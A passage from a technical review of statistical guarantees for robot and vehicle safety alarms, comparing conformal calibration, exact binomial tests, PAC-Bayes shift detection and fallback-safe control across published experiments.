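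A planner that declines every mission has zero loss, just as an alarm that always sounds has no misses, so Iqbal and Kumar report how often their planners declined. With 100 calibration robots and a 5% limit on average loss, planners that predicted the outcome of each route declined 7% to 8% of missions on a four-legged robot, while a planner that had learned only which route to prefer declined about 32%. On a humanoid robot, the rates were 35% to 36% for the planners that predicted outcomes and 57% for the one that had learned only preferences. Loss reached 5.7% and 5.8% in individual divisions of the humanoid data, which the guarantee allows because it limits only the average.

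A developer can also skip the correction and accept a looser limit. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that when the developer picks from m settings using n calibration cases, the expected loss can exceed the limit by an amount of order √(log m / n). Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives an explicit formula for independent cases. With 101 settings, it allows an excess of about 22 percentage points at 100 calibration cases and 2.5 points at 10,000. These figures are worst cases, and Angelopoulos proves much smaller ones for losses that change smoothly. In experiments by Aldirawi and colleagues, methods that allow for this sampling error controlled the loss more steadily than corrections like the one Iqbal and Kumar used. Of these options, though, only the correction still guarantees a limit near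 5% for every bounded loss when the sample is 30 or 100 cases.

### Fire alarms, test flights and human feedback

In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) applied the alarm rule to YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, two public programs that look for fire and smoke in camera images. Both output a confidence between 0 and 1, and users commonly sound the alarm above a fixed value such as 0.5. At that value, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%. Sandireddy instead split 4,306 test images randomly in half, set each program's threshold using the fire and smoke images in one half, and measured the errors on the other half, repeating this 200 times.

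| Limit on the miss rate | YOLOv8n: missed | YOLOv8n: false alarms | YOLOv5s: missed | YOLOv5s: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 1.3% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 6.9% |

False alarms rise steeply at the 1% limit because the programs give some real fires a confidence of zero, and no threshold can separate those images from harmless ones. The guarantee also applies only to fire and smoke images as a whole, so the miss rate can exceed the limit on harder kinds of image. At the 5% limit, YOLOv8n caught 99.6% of images with both fire and smoke but only 91.8% of those with smoke alone, which Sandireddy notes is often the first sign of a fire. A developer who needs the 95% guarantee to hold for smoke alone has to calibrate on at least 19 smoke-only images.

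Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, simulated a manoeuvre with an aircraft whose exact characteristics the pilot doesn't know. Their alarm has to sound a quarter of a second before the sideways acceleration becomes too large. They calibrated it separately on ten sets of 50 unsafe simulated runs and tested it on 500 trajectories. The average miss rate stayed below its limit. Of the scores they compared, the acceleration predicted for a quarter of a second ahead gave far fewer false alarms than the current acceleration. It also did better than their general-purpose score, which measures how closely the predicted state resembles earlier unsafe and safe ones. But a developer can use predicted acceleration only if the definition of "unsafe" is as simple as a limit on acceleration.

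Sometimes nobody can write down a definition of unsafe. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, had a person watch simulated drone flights and stop any that looked unsafe. The alarm sounds when the drone's state comes within a set distance of a state at which the person stopped a flight. To choose that distance, they measured the distance from each of these unsafe states to the nearest other one. With 25 unsafe flights and a limit of 5%, the alarm distance is the largest of these 25 measurements. They prove that the guarantee holds even though they use the same 25 flights to build the score and to calibrate it. Setting aside ten flights for calibration would have left only 15 for building the score and raised the lowest limit they could guarantee from 1/26 (3.8%) to 1/11 (9.1%).

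In tests on 500 flights, repeated with 20 sets of training data, the misses stayed within the limit. The alarm gave fewer false alarms when the score also accounted for the distance to the nearest safe state. The method also worked on camera images from a drone meant to fly through a gate. The person had stopped 45 of 200 flights, and the alarm used 30 of those.

Feldman and colleagues also tested the alarm on events that differed from the calibration events. They calibrated it on collisions from flights that started in one half of a room, and then let more and more flights start in the other half, where the drone hit different pillars. The miss rate rose well above the 5% limit. When a quarter of the calibration flights had started in the other half, the miss rate stayed near 5% regardless of how many later flights started there. An alarm's miss rate can therefore stay near its limit when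 some kinds of unsafe event become more or less common, provided that the calibration set includes every kind.

Acting on an alarm can cause the same problem. With its original controller, a simulated drone crashed in 52% of flights. When Feldman and colleagues made the controller steer around the region that triggers the alarm, the drone still crashed in 32%, because it now hit the corners of the obstacles, where it had rarely crashed before. Crashes fell to 14% when they instead left the controller unchanged until its planned path entered the region, then switched to a backup that steered towards a flight recorded as safe.

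## Average guarantees and guarantees for one calibration set

Luo and colleagues argue that guaranteeing a miss rate of at most ε takes a number of unsafe events proportional to 1/ε² with standard learning theory, but only to 1/ε with their alarm rule, which uses conformal calibration. At a 5% limit, the standard learning theory calculation gives about 600 events and theirs gives 19. An exact binomial calculation, which is just as standard, gives 59. Most of the apparent saving, from about 600 to 59, therefore comes from replacing a loose bound, and the rest, from 59 to 19, comes from accepting a weaker guarantee.

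### Why 600 events become 59

In the standard method that Luo and colleagues describe, an alarm meets the limit if

observed miss rate + √(ln(1/δ)/(2M)) ≤ ε

The square root is the one-sided margin from Hoeffding's inequality. Even an alarm with no misses in the sample needs ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) events, which is 600 when ε and δ are both 5%. Luo and colleagues call this margin "already the tightest bound possible up to constants". That is true for error rates near 50%, but rare errors have a much smaller variance, which Hoeffding's inequality does not use. The failure-free test uses the exact probability of catching every event, so it needs only 59 events for the same ε and δ.

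| Limit on the miss rate | Hoeffding, no misses, 95% confidence | Exact binomial, no misses, 95% confidence | Conformal calibration, average guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 15,000 | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1.5 million | 2,995 | 999 |

When the limit falls from 5% to 1%, the Hoeffding count grows 25-fold and the other two grow about fivefold. The exact test's count therefore grows as 1/ε, the rate that Luo and colleagues attribute to conformal calibration. The same holds when the tester allows some misses. For example, a plan that allows four misses needs 181 events at a 5% limit and 913 at 1%.

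At each of these limits, the exact test needs about three times as many events as conformal calibration. The factor is roughly ln(1/δ), so it depends on the confidence level but barely on the limit. At 99% confidence, it is about 4.6.

### The miss rate of one calibrated alarm

The true miss rate of a developer's alarm depends on the calibration set and, as *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) notes, is fixed once calibration is done. An average guarantee limits only the mean of this rate across calibration sets, while a high-confidence guarantee limits the rate of the developer's own alarm, except with probability δ.

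For independent events, the distribution of this rate is easy to derive. Give each calibration event a number, equal to the share of all unsafe events that have a higher predicted distance. If there are no ties, these M numbers are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, however the distances are distributed. With the threshold at the largest distance, the alarm's miss rate is the smallest of the M numbers. It exceeds x only if all of them do, so

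P(miss rate > x) = (1 − x)^M

Statisticians call this the Beta(1, M) distribution, and its mean is 1/(M + 1). With 19 events, the mean is exactly 5%, but 38% of calibration sets (0.95¹⁹) produce an alarm that misses more than 5%. About 14% produce one that misses more than 10%, and one in 20 produces one that misses more than 14.6%. Half of the alarms miss less than 3.6%, but those with high miss rates raise the average to 5%. If the developer uses the largest of 59 distances instead, only 4.8% of calibration sets produce an alarm that misses more than 5%.

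The same formula gives the chance that a fixed alarm with miss rate x passes a failure-free test. If a fixed threshold would make the alarm miss exactly 5% of unsafe events, the calibrated threshold falls below it only if all M calibration distances do. In that case, the alarm with the fixed threshold would have caught all M events. Tuning an alarm therefore takes exactly as many events as verifying a fixed one for the same guarantee. Luo and colleagues reason that it should take at least as many, and perhaps more.

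This also explains how 30 events can be too few to certify an alarm but enough to tune one. With 30 events, 21% of calibration sets produce an alarm whose miss rate exceeds 5%. If a finished alarm catches 30 events in a row, that result supports the 5% limit at the same δ of 21%. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but Luo and colleagues require only a low average miss rate across calibration sets when they tune the alarm.

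### More events shrink the excess but not the share of bad alarms

With a larger calibration set, the conformal rule can lower the threshold to the k-th largest distance, where k is ε(M + 1) rounded down. The miss rate then follows the Beta(k, M + 1 − k) distribution, whose mean is k/(M + 1). This mean equals the limit ε when ε(M + 1) is a whole number. Otherwise, *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) calculates that the mean is below the limit by less than 1/(M + 1).

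The alarm exceeds the limit when fewer than k of the calibration distances lie above the imagined 5% threshold. The chance of this is a binomial sum:

P(miss rate > ε) = sum over j from 0 to k − 1 of C(M, j) × εʲ × (1 − ε)^(M − j)

| Unsafe events | Position of the threshold from the top | Alarms that exceed 5% | Miss rate that one alarm in 20 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 38% | 14.6% |
| 99 | 5 | 44% | 9.0% |
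| 999 | 50 | 48% | 6.2% |
| 9,999 | 500 | 49% | 5.4% |

The rule aims for an average of exactly 5%, so with plenty of data the result is above 5% about half the time. With more events, the alarms that exceed the limit do so by less, but they don't become rarer. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) likewise points out that the average guarantee controls only the mean of the distribution of results across calibration sets, while the tail shows how often an unfavourable set occurs.

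Sandireddy used a large collection of fire images, and the miss rate had a standard deviation of about one percentage point across the 200 random splits. When an alarm's miss rate exceeded the limit, it was therefore usually by a small amount. The Lyft driving experiment had about 50 calibration events. For a calibration set of that size, the Beta distribution gives a standard deviation of roughly two to four percentage points for limits from 2% to 10%.

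### The objection of Farid and colleagues

Farid and colleagues made this point against an early version of Luo and colleagues' paper. They applied conformal calibration with a 5% limit to their toy problem of a robot whose failures depend partly on an unobserved number. Over many simulated data sets, the average miss rate stayed below 5%, but the predictors' miss rates varied so much that one standard deviation above the average exceeded the limit. They concluded that a designer with only one data set has no guarantee that the resulting predictor meets the limit.

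The Beta distribution confirms this conclusion beyond the toy problem, because any score without ties gives the same distribution of miss rates. For an alarm calibrated on 30 unsafe events, the mean miss rate is 3.2% and the standard deviation is 3.1 points, so an error bar of one standard deviation would reach 6.3%.

Farid and colleagues also say that reducing the share of bad predictors is "non-trivial" in conformal prediction, whereas their PAC-Bayes method only requires a smaller δ. This criticism is wrong for an alarm with one threshold. If the threshold stays at the largest distance, raising the number of events from 19 to 59 cuts the share of bad alarms from 38% to 4.8%, and 90 events cut it below 1%. Farid and colleagues add that a modification of conformal prediction with high-probability guarantees is computationally intractable except in very simple settings. But the work they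 cite concerns guarantees that hold separately for different kinds of new case, which are much harder to achieve.

Their own method needs more failed runs for the same confidence. Suppose a developer applies their PAC-Bayes bound to the failed runs alone, with a 5% limit on the miss rate, 95% confidence and no misses. Even if training leaves the predictor at its prior, the square-root form of the bound needs about 1,470 failures and the Kullback-Leibler form needs 119. The developer may use those failures to train the whole predictor, whereas the count of 59 covers only the choice of a threshold for a score trained on other data.

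### One driver and a whole fleet

In the later version of their paper, Luo and colleagues don't cite this criticism, but they compare the two kinds of guarantee and defend the weaker one. They argue that conformal calibration rests on weaker assumptions, that its guarantee always holds instead of holding with probability 1 − δ, and that this guarantee is enough for a driver who will rarely face more than one collision.

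A high-confidence limit on the miss rate requires calibration clips that are independent of each other, and a new clip that comes from the same distribution and is independent of them. Later clips may depend on each other in any way. Luo and colleagues' example of related clips from one driving scene meets these conditions. They say it violates the assumptions of learning theory because they define that theory's guarantee as covering a series of independent failures. The weaker assumption of exchangeability does help when the calibration events themselves are exchangeable but dependent, such as clips drawn without replacement from a small archive.

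The average guarantee has no δ because its single probability combines the risk of an unlucky calibration set with the risk of missing the next event, so the absence of δ isn't an advantage either. An alarm set at the largest of 59 distances has both an average guarantee of 1.7% and 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%.

The argument about a single driver is better. Before anyone knows how well the calibration turned out, a driver who will meet one unsafe event has at most a 5% chance of getting no warning. Knowing how much of that 5% comes from a poorly calibrated alarm, and how much from events that even a well-calibrated alarm would miss, would not change the driver's risk.

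Luo and colleagues accept that a fleet owner may find the guarantee less reassuring, because related situations on the road could make several alarms fail together. But even if the unsafe events are independent, the cars share one threshold, so an unlucky calibration set affects all of them. With 19 calibration events, the chance that the alarm misses an unsafe event is 5%, but after one miss, the chance that it misses the next is 9.5%.

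Suppose the fleet meets 100 independent unsafe events.

| | Alarm that misses exactly 5% | Threshold at the largest of 19 distances | Threshold at the largest of 59 distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected misses | 5 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Chance of no misses | 0.6% | 16% | 37% |
| Chance of more than 10 misses | 1.1% | 13% | 0.5% |

The average guarantee is enough for an owner who cares only about the expected number of misses, but not for one who would be ruined by more than ten. Calibrating on 19 events makes more than ten misses about twelve times as likely as with an alarm known to miss 5%. Luo and colleagues suggest insurance for users who cannot accept such variation. But an insurer that covers the whole fleet takes on the same shared risk, and adding more cars with the same alarm does not spread it.

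Their measurements of how much the miss rate varied between random splits do not address this risk, because each split produced a new threshold, while a fleet keeps using the same one.

### Setting the threshold with high confidence

A developer who wants 95% confidence can keep the conformal procedure but choose a more cautious position in the sorted list. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) presents this approach as an "umbrella algorithm", so called because it works with any method that produces a score. Neyman-Pearson classification means limiting the more serious error and then minimizing the other.

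The algorithm randomly splits the unsafe events in half. It trains the score on one half and the safe cases, then sorts the scores of the other half. For each position k from the top, it calculates the binomial sum given above, which is the chance that an alarm with its threshold there exceeds the limit. It then picks the least cautious position for which this chance is at most δ.

At a 5% limit and 95% confidence, setting the threshold at the largest distance requires 59 unsafe events, the second-largest requires 93 and the third-largest requires 124. The fixed test plans that allow zero, one and two misses require the same numbers. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that if the most cautious position cannot meet the requirement, no other position can, so 59 is the minimum for this method. A developer who also has to train the score needs 118 unsafe events if the algorithm divides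 them equally between training and calibration. If the score already exists, as in the experiments of Luo and colleagues, the developer can use all the events for calibration.

Tong and colleagues compared the umbrella algorithm with the common practice of choosing the threshold at which the observed error is just within the limit. They simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases, about half from each class. With the common practice, only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the observed error over five parts of the data, did no better. With the umbrella algorithm, at least 95% of the classifiers met the limit.

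The underlying calculation dates back at least to *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012), which proved that ordinary conformal calibration at a limit of ε automatically gives a high-confidence guarantee at some higher limit E. The last column of the table of bad alarms gives E for 95% confidence and ε = 5%. Vovk also shows how E depends on the bound used. With 999 events, Hoeffding's inequality gives E = 8.9%, a bound that uses the lower variance of rare errors gives 7.3%, and the exact binomial calculation gives 6.2%.

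Vovk calls the Hoeffding version "somewhat crude". The recipe based on it requires more than 599 events when ε and δ are both 5%, which explains the earlier figure of 600. Both this version and the exact one are still in use. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) states the Beta distribution but summarises the guarantee with a Hoeffding margin, which would be 16 percentage points for 59 events. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), which concerns predicting the states a system can reach, calculates the calibration set size directly from the Beta distribution.

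*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* reaches the same thresholds with a method that also works for errors that vary in severity. The developer calculates an upper confidence limit on the miss rate at every threshold, starts at the most cautious threshold and relaxes it for as long as the upper limit stays below ε. Checking many thresholds this way requires no union bound, because the true miss rate can only rise as the threshold gets less cautious. The procedure can end at a threshold whose true miss rate exceeds ε only if it passes the point where the true rate equals ε. It passes that point only if the upper limit there is too low, which happens with probability at most δ.

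The same paper presents Hoeffding's inequality only as an illustration. For errors that either happen or don't, it recommends always using the exact binomial limit, which brings the minimum back to 59. For errors that vary in degree, it recommends a bound that adapts to the variance of the losses. It also traces this kind of guarantee to the tolerance regions of the 1940s, which statisticians designed to contain a chosen fraction of future cases with a chosen confidence.

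### Alarms with several settings

The argument about relaxing a threshold step by step fails if the settings have no natural order. Suppose an alarm sounds when the predicted distance is below one value or the predicted time to collision is below another. Raising one value while lowering the other may increase or reduce the miss rate. *Learn then Test* (2021) handles such cases by testing, for each combination of values, the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit. The developer calculates how surprising the data would be under each hypothesis, corrects for multiple tests, and keeps the combinations whose hypotheses are still rejected.

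With 20 combinations and the union bound, a combination that misses no unsafe events needs 117 of them to meet the 5% limit at 95% confidence. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives the algorithm with a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which would need about 1,200 events. The developer can avoid the union bound by fixing the order of the combinations beforehand, testing them in that order and stopping at the first one that fails. Each test can then use the full δ of 5%, so the minimum is 59 events again.

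The method can also limit the miss rate and the false-positive rate together. It may then find no acceptable combination, because an alarm that always sounds meets the miss-rate limit but violates the false-positive limit.

### Paying with false alarms

A small sample can make a good finished alarm fail its test. When the developer uses the sample to set the alarm's threshold instead, a small sample pushes the threshold up and causes more false alarms. Suppose the scores of safe clips and unsafe events follow normal distributions of equal width, with means four standard deviations apart. A developer who knew both distributions exactly could miss 5% of unsafe events and flag 0.9% of safe clips. The table gives the median false-positive rate when the developer has to set the threshold from a calibration sample.

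| Unsafe events | False alarms, average guarantee of 5% | False alarms, 5% limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1.4% | 100% |
| 59 | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 999 | 0.9% | 1.3% |

With 59 events, the high-confidence guarantee causes about four times as many false alarms as the average one. With 999, the difference is small.

The extra events are hard to collect only when they belong to the rarer class. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) sets a robot monitor's threshold using successful runs, so its limit applies to false alarms. For a robot that usually succeeds, collecting 59 successful runs instead of 19 takes little extra effort.

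Tong and colleagues advise developers with too few events to raise either the limit or δ. They illustrate the trade-off with historical data on state-led mass killings, in which only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded the start of one. The algorithm used half of the 60 for training and left 30 for choosing the threshold, so the lowest limit available at 90% confidence was 7.4%. They suggest a limit of 20% on missed killings if political scientists want false alarms on no more than 40% of the other observations.

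## Guarantees about the outcome of the task

The owner of a robot usually wants to know whether it still does its job or whether a whole trip will end safely, and an error rate doesn't measure either directly. Some guarantees do address such outcomes directly, and they can require little data. One method has needed only three or four trials to detect that a robot had become worse at its task, and another needs no examples of failure. But each of these guarantees lacks some information that a limit on the miss rate would provide.

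### Detecting that a robot does worse than in training

A robot arm trained to pick up mugs may later have to pick up bowls. Many detectors look for such changes by comparing new camera images with the training images, so a change of lighting can set them off even if the robot still performs well. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector that monitors the robot's results instead. Each trial gets a penalty between 0 and 1, such as 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failed one. The detector raises an alarm when the average penalty in the new conditions is higher than chance can explain.

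The method starts with an upper bound B on the robot's expected cost in the training conditions, which comes from a PAC-Bayes bound. The usual version of that bound covers an average over many control programs, but a robot in the field runs only one, so Farid and colleagues use a variant that holds for a single program drawn from the distribution. The robot then makes n trials in the new conditions, with an average cost of ĉ, and the alarm sounds if

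ĉ − √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)) − B > 0

The square root is Hoeffding's one-sided margin for the new trials. B is too low with probability at most δ, and the margin is too small with probability at most δ′. If the new conditions are no worse than the training conditions, the probability of an alarm is therefore at most δ + δ′.

For the grasping test, Farid and colleagues trained the program on 500 simulated mugs and reported a bound of 0.1 at δ = 0.01. They set the total probability of a false alarm at 5%, which leaves δ′ = 0.04. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, the alarm sounded after four trials in simulation and after three on a real arm. It did not sound for new mugs.

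A few trials were enough because the arm failed at nearly every bowl. Fewer trials are needed when the observed cost is further above the bound.

| Observed cost minus the bound | Trials needed at δ′ = 0.04 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 41 |
| 0.1 | 161 |
| 0.05 | 644 |
| 0.01 | about 16,100 |

A robot whose true failure rate is 5 percentage points above the bound has only about an even chance of showing an excess that large in 644 trials, so detecting it reliably takes more trials. The number is this high partly because the test again uses Hoeffding's inequality. Since a grasp either succeeds or fails, the tester could instead use an exact binomial test, which needs about 140 trials to distinguish an observed failure rate of 15% from a bound of 10%.

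Farid and colleagues also moved the mugs, which in training had stood within a square 10 centimetres wide. The real arm tried ten mugs at each of several wider ranges, and the alarm sounded only when the range reached 50 centimetres. With ten trials the margin is 0.40, so the alarm sounds only if at least six fail. An arm whose failure rate had risen from 10% to 40% would usually not trigger it.

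The reported bound of 0.1 doesn't match the printed formula, which gives at least 0.14 with 500 mugs and δ = 0.01, even if the arm never failed in training. Farid and colleagues may have used the Kullback-Leibler form, an intermediate step in the same proof, which could give 0.1 if the arm failed on no more than about 3% of the training mugs. The difference hardly matters for the bowls, since three failures in three attempts trigger the alarm under either bound.

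The 5% limit holds only if the tester fixes the number of trials in advance, but Farid and colleagues plotted the result after every bowl. They leave a version for trials that arrive one at a time to future work. A tester who plans to check the results five times could use a fifth of δ′ for each check, and four failures in a row would still trigger the alarm.

The method's main strength is that it rarely reacts to changes that barely affect the expected cost. In another experiment, a simulated drone flew through randomly placed obstacles, and its cost rose as it came closer to one. Farid and colleagues reduced the number of obstacles from nine to four, which left the expected cost almost the same. Two standard detectors based on the outputs of the drone's neural network reported a change in 100% and 98.6% of the data sets, while the cost-based alarm did so in 0.1%.

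It can also detect changes that the robot's sensors miss. On a real drone, ten flights in front of a fan triggered the alarm at the highest wind speed, about 5 metres per second, although the drone's depth images could not show wind. But ten flights through narrower gaps did not trigger it. The robot also has to fail before anyone can count the failure. That is acceptable when the failure is a dropped bowl, but not when a car would have to crash several times. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted outcomes instead, which would make the guarantee depend on the predictions.

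### What the answer "unknown" hides

In an extended version of the work, Farid and colleagues added a second verdict, that the new conditions are no worse than the training conditions. It uses a lower bound L on the training cost and requires

L − ĉ − √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)) ≥ 0

If neither test succeeds, the result is "unknown". Farid and colleagues define a false negative as a verdict of "no worse" when conditions have become worse, and they also limit its probability to 5%. A result of "unknown" never counts as an error, so a detector that always returned "unknown" would have false-positive and false-negative rates of zero without needing any trials.

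The method can guarantee low error rates from ten trials because it returns "unknown" when the data are too few to support a verdict. The owner then still has to decide whether to keep the robot running. In the drone simulations, neither verdict was ever wrong, but the method mostly returned "unknown" in conditions similar to those in training. The guarantees don't limit missed changes if the owner treats "unknown" as safe, or needless stops if the owner treats it as unsafe.

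Allowing more errors shrinks the range of "unknown" results. With ten trials, the margin is 0.40 at a total error probability of 5%, 0.22 at 40% and 0.08 at 90%. For safety-critical uses, Farid and colleagues suggest allowing false alarms up to 90% of the time but wrong "no worse" verdicts only 10% of the time. An alarm is then weak evidence of a change, but a "no worse" verdict is still informative.

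A robot tested in exactly its training conditions gets a verdict of "no worse" at most 5% of the time, however many trials it makes. In those conditions, the verdict requires either that L is above the true training cost or that the new trials make the robot look better than it is by more than the margin. The method limits the combined probability of these two errors to 5%. In practice, a robot can get the verdict only when the new conditions are clearly easier.

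If a program rarely fails, hardly any conditions could be clearly easier for it. Even if the robot succeeds in every new trial, the verdict that the new conditions are easier requires L to be at least as large as the margin, and therefore above zero. With 500 training mugs, the printed formula puts L at least 0.14 below the observed training cost, so a program that failed on fewer than 14% of them cannot get the verdict. With 10,000 training environments, that threshold is 3.3%. A program that fails once in 1,000 trials would need about 12 million training environments for L to rise above zero.

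A tighter bound would reduce these numbers but not remove the difficulty. If a robot fails once in 1,000 trials in training, even an exact test at δ′ = 0.04 requires at least 3,200 new trials without a failure to show that it fails no more often elsewhere. If it never fails in training conditions, no finite number of trials can show that its failure rate elsewhere is also exactly zero. The method suits robots that fail often enough for a change to show up quickly, which very safe systems do not.

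### Reading the false-positive limit after an alarm

Farid and colleagues conclude from their theorem that when the detector reports a change for the worse, the conditions "may be WD" (within the training distribution) with a probability of at most δ + δ′. The theorem doesn't support this. It limits how often the detector reports such a change when conditions are no worse, but they read it as a limit on how often conditions are no worse after such a report.

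The two can differ widely when real changes are rare, as they did for the car alarm on ordinary roads. If conditions get worse in one of every 100 deployments and the alarm always detects it, 83% of the alarms are still false at a false-positive rate of 5%. Neither the training data nor the new trials show how common real changes are.

The false-negative limit has the same problem. If nearly all of a fleet's deployments are to harsh conditions, most of its "no worse" verdicts could be wrong, even though the method gives wrong verdicts in at most 5% of harsh deployments. The calculations for both limits are sound, and only this interpretation is wrong.

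### Monitors that limit only false alarms

A robot that usually succeeds produces many successful runs and few failures, and its developer may not know what the failures will look like. Sentinel, which Agia and colleagues introduced in 2024 to monitor robot arms and mobile robots, needs only successful runs to set its threshold. It works with control programs that choose movements partly at random. Such a program predicts a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few, then predicts again, so consecutive predictions overlap in time. A program working normally makes similar predictions for the overlapping period, while one that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right makes different predictions for it.

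Two predictions may differ by chance, so Sentinel draws many from each step and measures the distance between the two sets. It adds up these distances over the run and sounds an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The developer sets the threshold from the final totals of earlier successful runs, using the same ranking argument as conformal calibration. With 19 successful runs, the chance of an alarm at any time during a new successful run is at most 5%.

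This limit covers the whole run, even though Sentinel checks the total at every step. The total can only grow, so it passes the threshold during a run only if the final total is above it. The developer therefore needs only the final total from each run, and the strong dependence between consecutive steps doesn't matter. Like the other conformal limits, this one holds on average over calibration sets. Having 95% confidence that it holds for the developer's own calibration set takes 59 successful runs instead of 19.

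The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. A program may consistently put an object in the wrong place, and its total will then look like that of a successful run. Agia and colleagues therefore add another detector, a vision language model (an AI model that processes images and text), which uses a video of the run and a description of the task to judge whether the robot is making progress. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a judgement took 14 seconds on average, so they use this detector only for failures that don't need a quick response.

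Together, the two detectors caught more than 97% of the failures in their simulated and real tests. The guarantee does not cover that figure, which describes only the failures in those tests. The 5% limit on false alarms does not cover the language model either. Because the robot stops if either detector raises an alarm, the combined system's false-alarm rate can be as high as 5% plus the language model's own rate, which no theorem limits.

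This kind of guarantee remains in use. The 2026 detectors for two-armed robots and for robots that follow written instructions, described earlier, are also calibrated on normal runs. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, presents monitoring that detects impending failures "without requiring failure data". Developers can build the monitor without such data, but they still have to collect failures to measure how many it misses. They can reasonably add such a monitor to a robot that already meets its safety requirement by other means, since the limit on false alarms ensures that the monitor will seldom interrupt good work, but that limit does not justify relaxing those other means.

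### One limit for a whole run

An alarm may check its surroundings ten times a second, so a limit on the miss rate per check guarantees little about the whole trip. Suppose each dangerous situation lasts 20 checks, and the alarm misses the first and catches the other 19. Its miss rate per check is 5%, but it is late every time. Applying the conformal rule to all the checks in a run would also break the rule's assumptions, because consecutive checks are strongly dependent.

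*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) avoids both problems by reducing each run to a single moment. The paper studies vehicles that use a neural network to estimate their position from camera images. A fault occurs when the error in this estimate exceeds a set tolerance. To stay safe, the vehicle needs an alarm no later than the first fault, and what the monitor would have done after that is irrelevant.

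For calibration, the developer records complete runs with the vehicle's true position, discards those without a fault, and keeps the monitor's anomaly score at the first fault in each of the remaining F runs. If these runs and the new run are independent draws from the same conditions, their first-fault scores are exchangeable, and the developer can apply the alarm rule of Luo and colleagues. The chance of missing a first fault is then at most ε + 1/(F + 1), and the developer can choose ε so that this sum equals the desired limit. A limit of 5% requires at least 20 runs with a fault. An alarm before the first fault doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it only makes the vehicle react sooner.

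A timely alarm is useless if the vehicle has no safe way to react. In one simulation by Sinha and colleagues, a drone had to cross a busy road, and its only safe response to losing its vision was to land beside the road. A version that didn't plan its landing until it had lost its vision came down on the road.

At every step, the full method therefore plans one route to carry out the task and another to reach a state in which the vehicle can stay safe without its camera, such as standing still. Both routes begin with the same movement, so the vehicle can still switch to the safe one if the alarm sounds at the next step. Sinha and colleagues prove that, if disturbances such as wind stay within known bounds, the vehicle stays within its safety limits in every run in which the alarm sounds no later than the first fault. The chance of an unsafe run is then no greater than the chance of missing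 a first fault.

This last step is more cautious than it has to be, because a run without a fault is safe anyway. The chance of an unsafe run is at most

P(fault) × (ε + 1/(F + 1))

and Sinha and colleagues drop the first factor. If a third of all runs have a fault and the limit on misses is 5%, at most 1.7% of runs are unsafe.

Their proof also contains an error that doesn't affect the result. They claim that, when the surroundings don't change, new runs with no alarm before the first fault have the same distribution as the calibration runs. In general they don't, since runs without an early alarm tend to have lower anomaly scores, which makes a miss more likely. The limit follows without this claim, because a new run unfolds exactly like a calibration run until an alarm sounds. Every run that ends badly would therefore also have had a first-fault score too low to trigger the alarm if it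 had been a calibration run, and the conformal rule limits how often that happens.

### An aircraft on a runway

Sinha and colleagues tested the method in a photo-realistic flight simulator. An aircraft had to taxi along a runway while staying within 6 metres of the centre line. A neural network trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, estimated the aircraft's position and heading. Each run had a one-in-three chance of bad conditions, such as rain, snow, darkness or a blurred camera, starting after 13 to 19 seconds. A fault was an error of more than 1.3 metres in position or 7 degrees in heading, and the safe response was to brake to a stop.

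The anomaly score came from another network that had learned to reproduce the clear-morning images and reproduced unfamiliar ones poorly. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The share of faults it missed stayed within the limit at every setting. It interrupted almost none of the fault-free runs, even at a limit of 5%. With a limit of 10% on unsafe runs, no aircraft left the runway.

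The absence of accidents is unsurprising. Only about a third of the runs had bad conditions, so a 10% limit on missed faults means that at most about 3% of all runs have one, and an aircraft may stay on the runway even then. The low false-alarm rate is more impressive because no theorem guarantees it, but an alarm counts as correct whenever the position estimate was bad. According to Sinha and colleagues, just over 80% of the aircraft that the alarm stopped would otherwise have left the runway, so up to a fifth of the stops were not needed to keep the aircraft on it.

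They also emphasise that calibration took far fewer samples than training, but they are comparing 100 runs with 40,000 images. Each run lasts more than 20 seconds and, at one control step per second, contains more than 20 images, so the developer needs the aircraft's true position for at least 2,000 images. Only the runs with a fault, probably about 30 of the 100, provide scores for the threshold. That is enough for a 5% limit, but a 1% limit needs 100 runs with a fault.

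### When conditions change after calibration

Calibration on rain and snow gives no assurance about low sun. Sinha and colleagues include such changes in their limit by adding a term for the difference between the first faults in calibration and those in use:

chance of a missed first fault ≤ ε + 1/(F + 1) + TV

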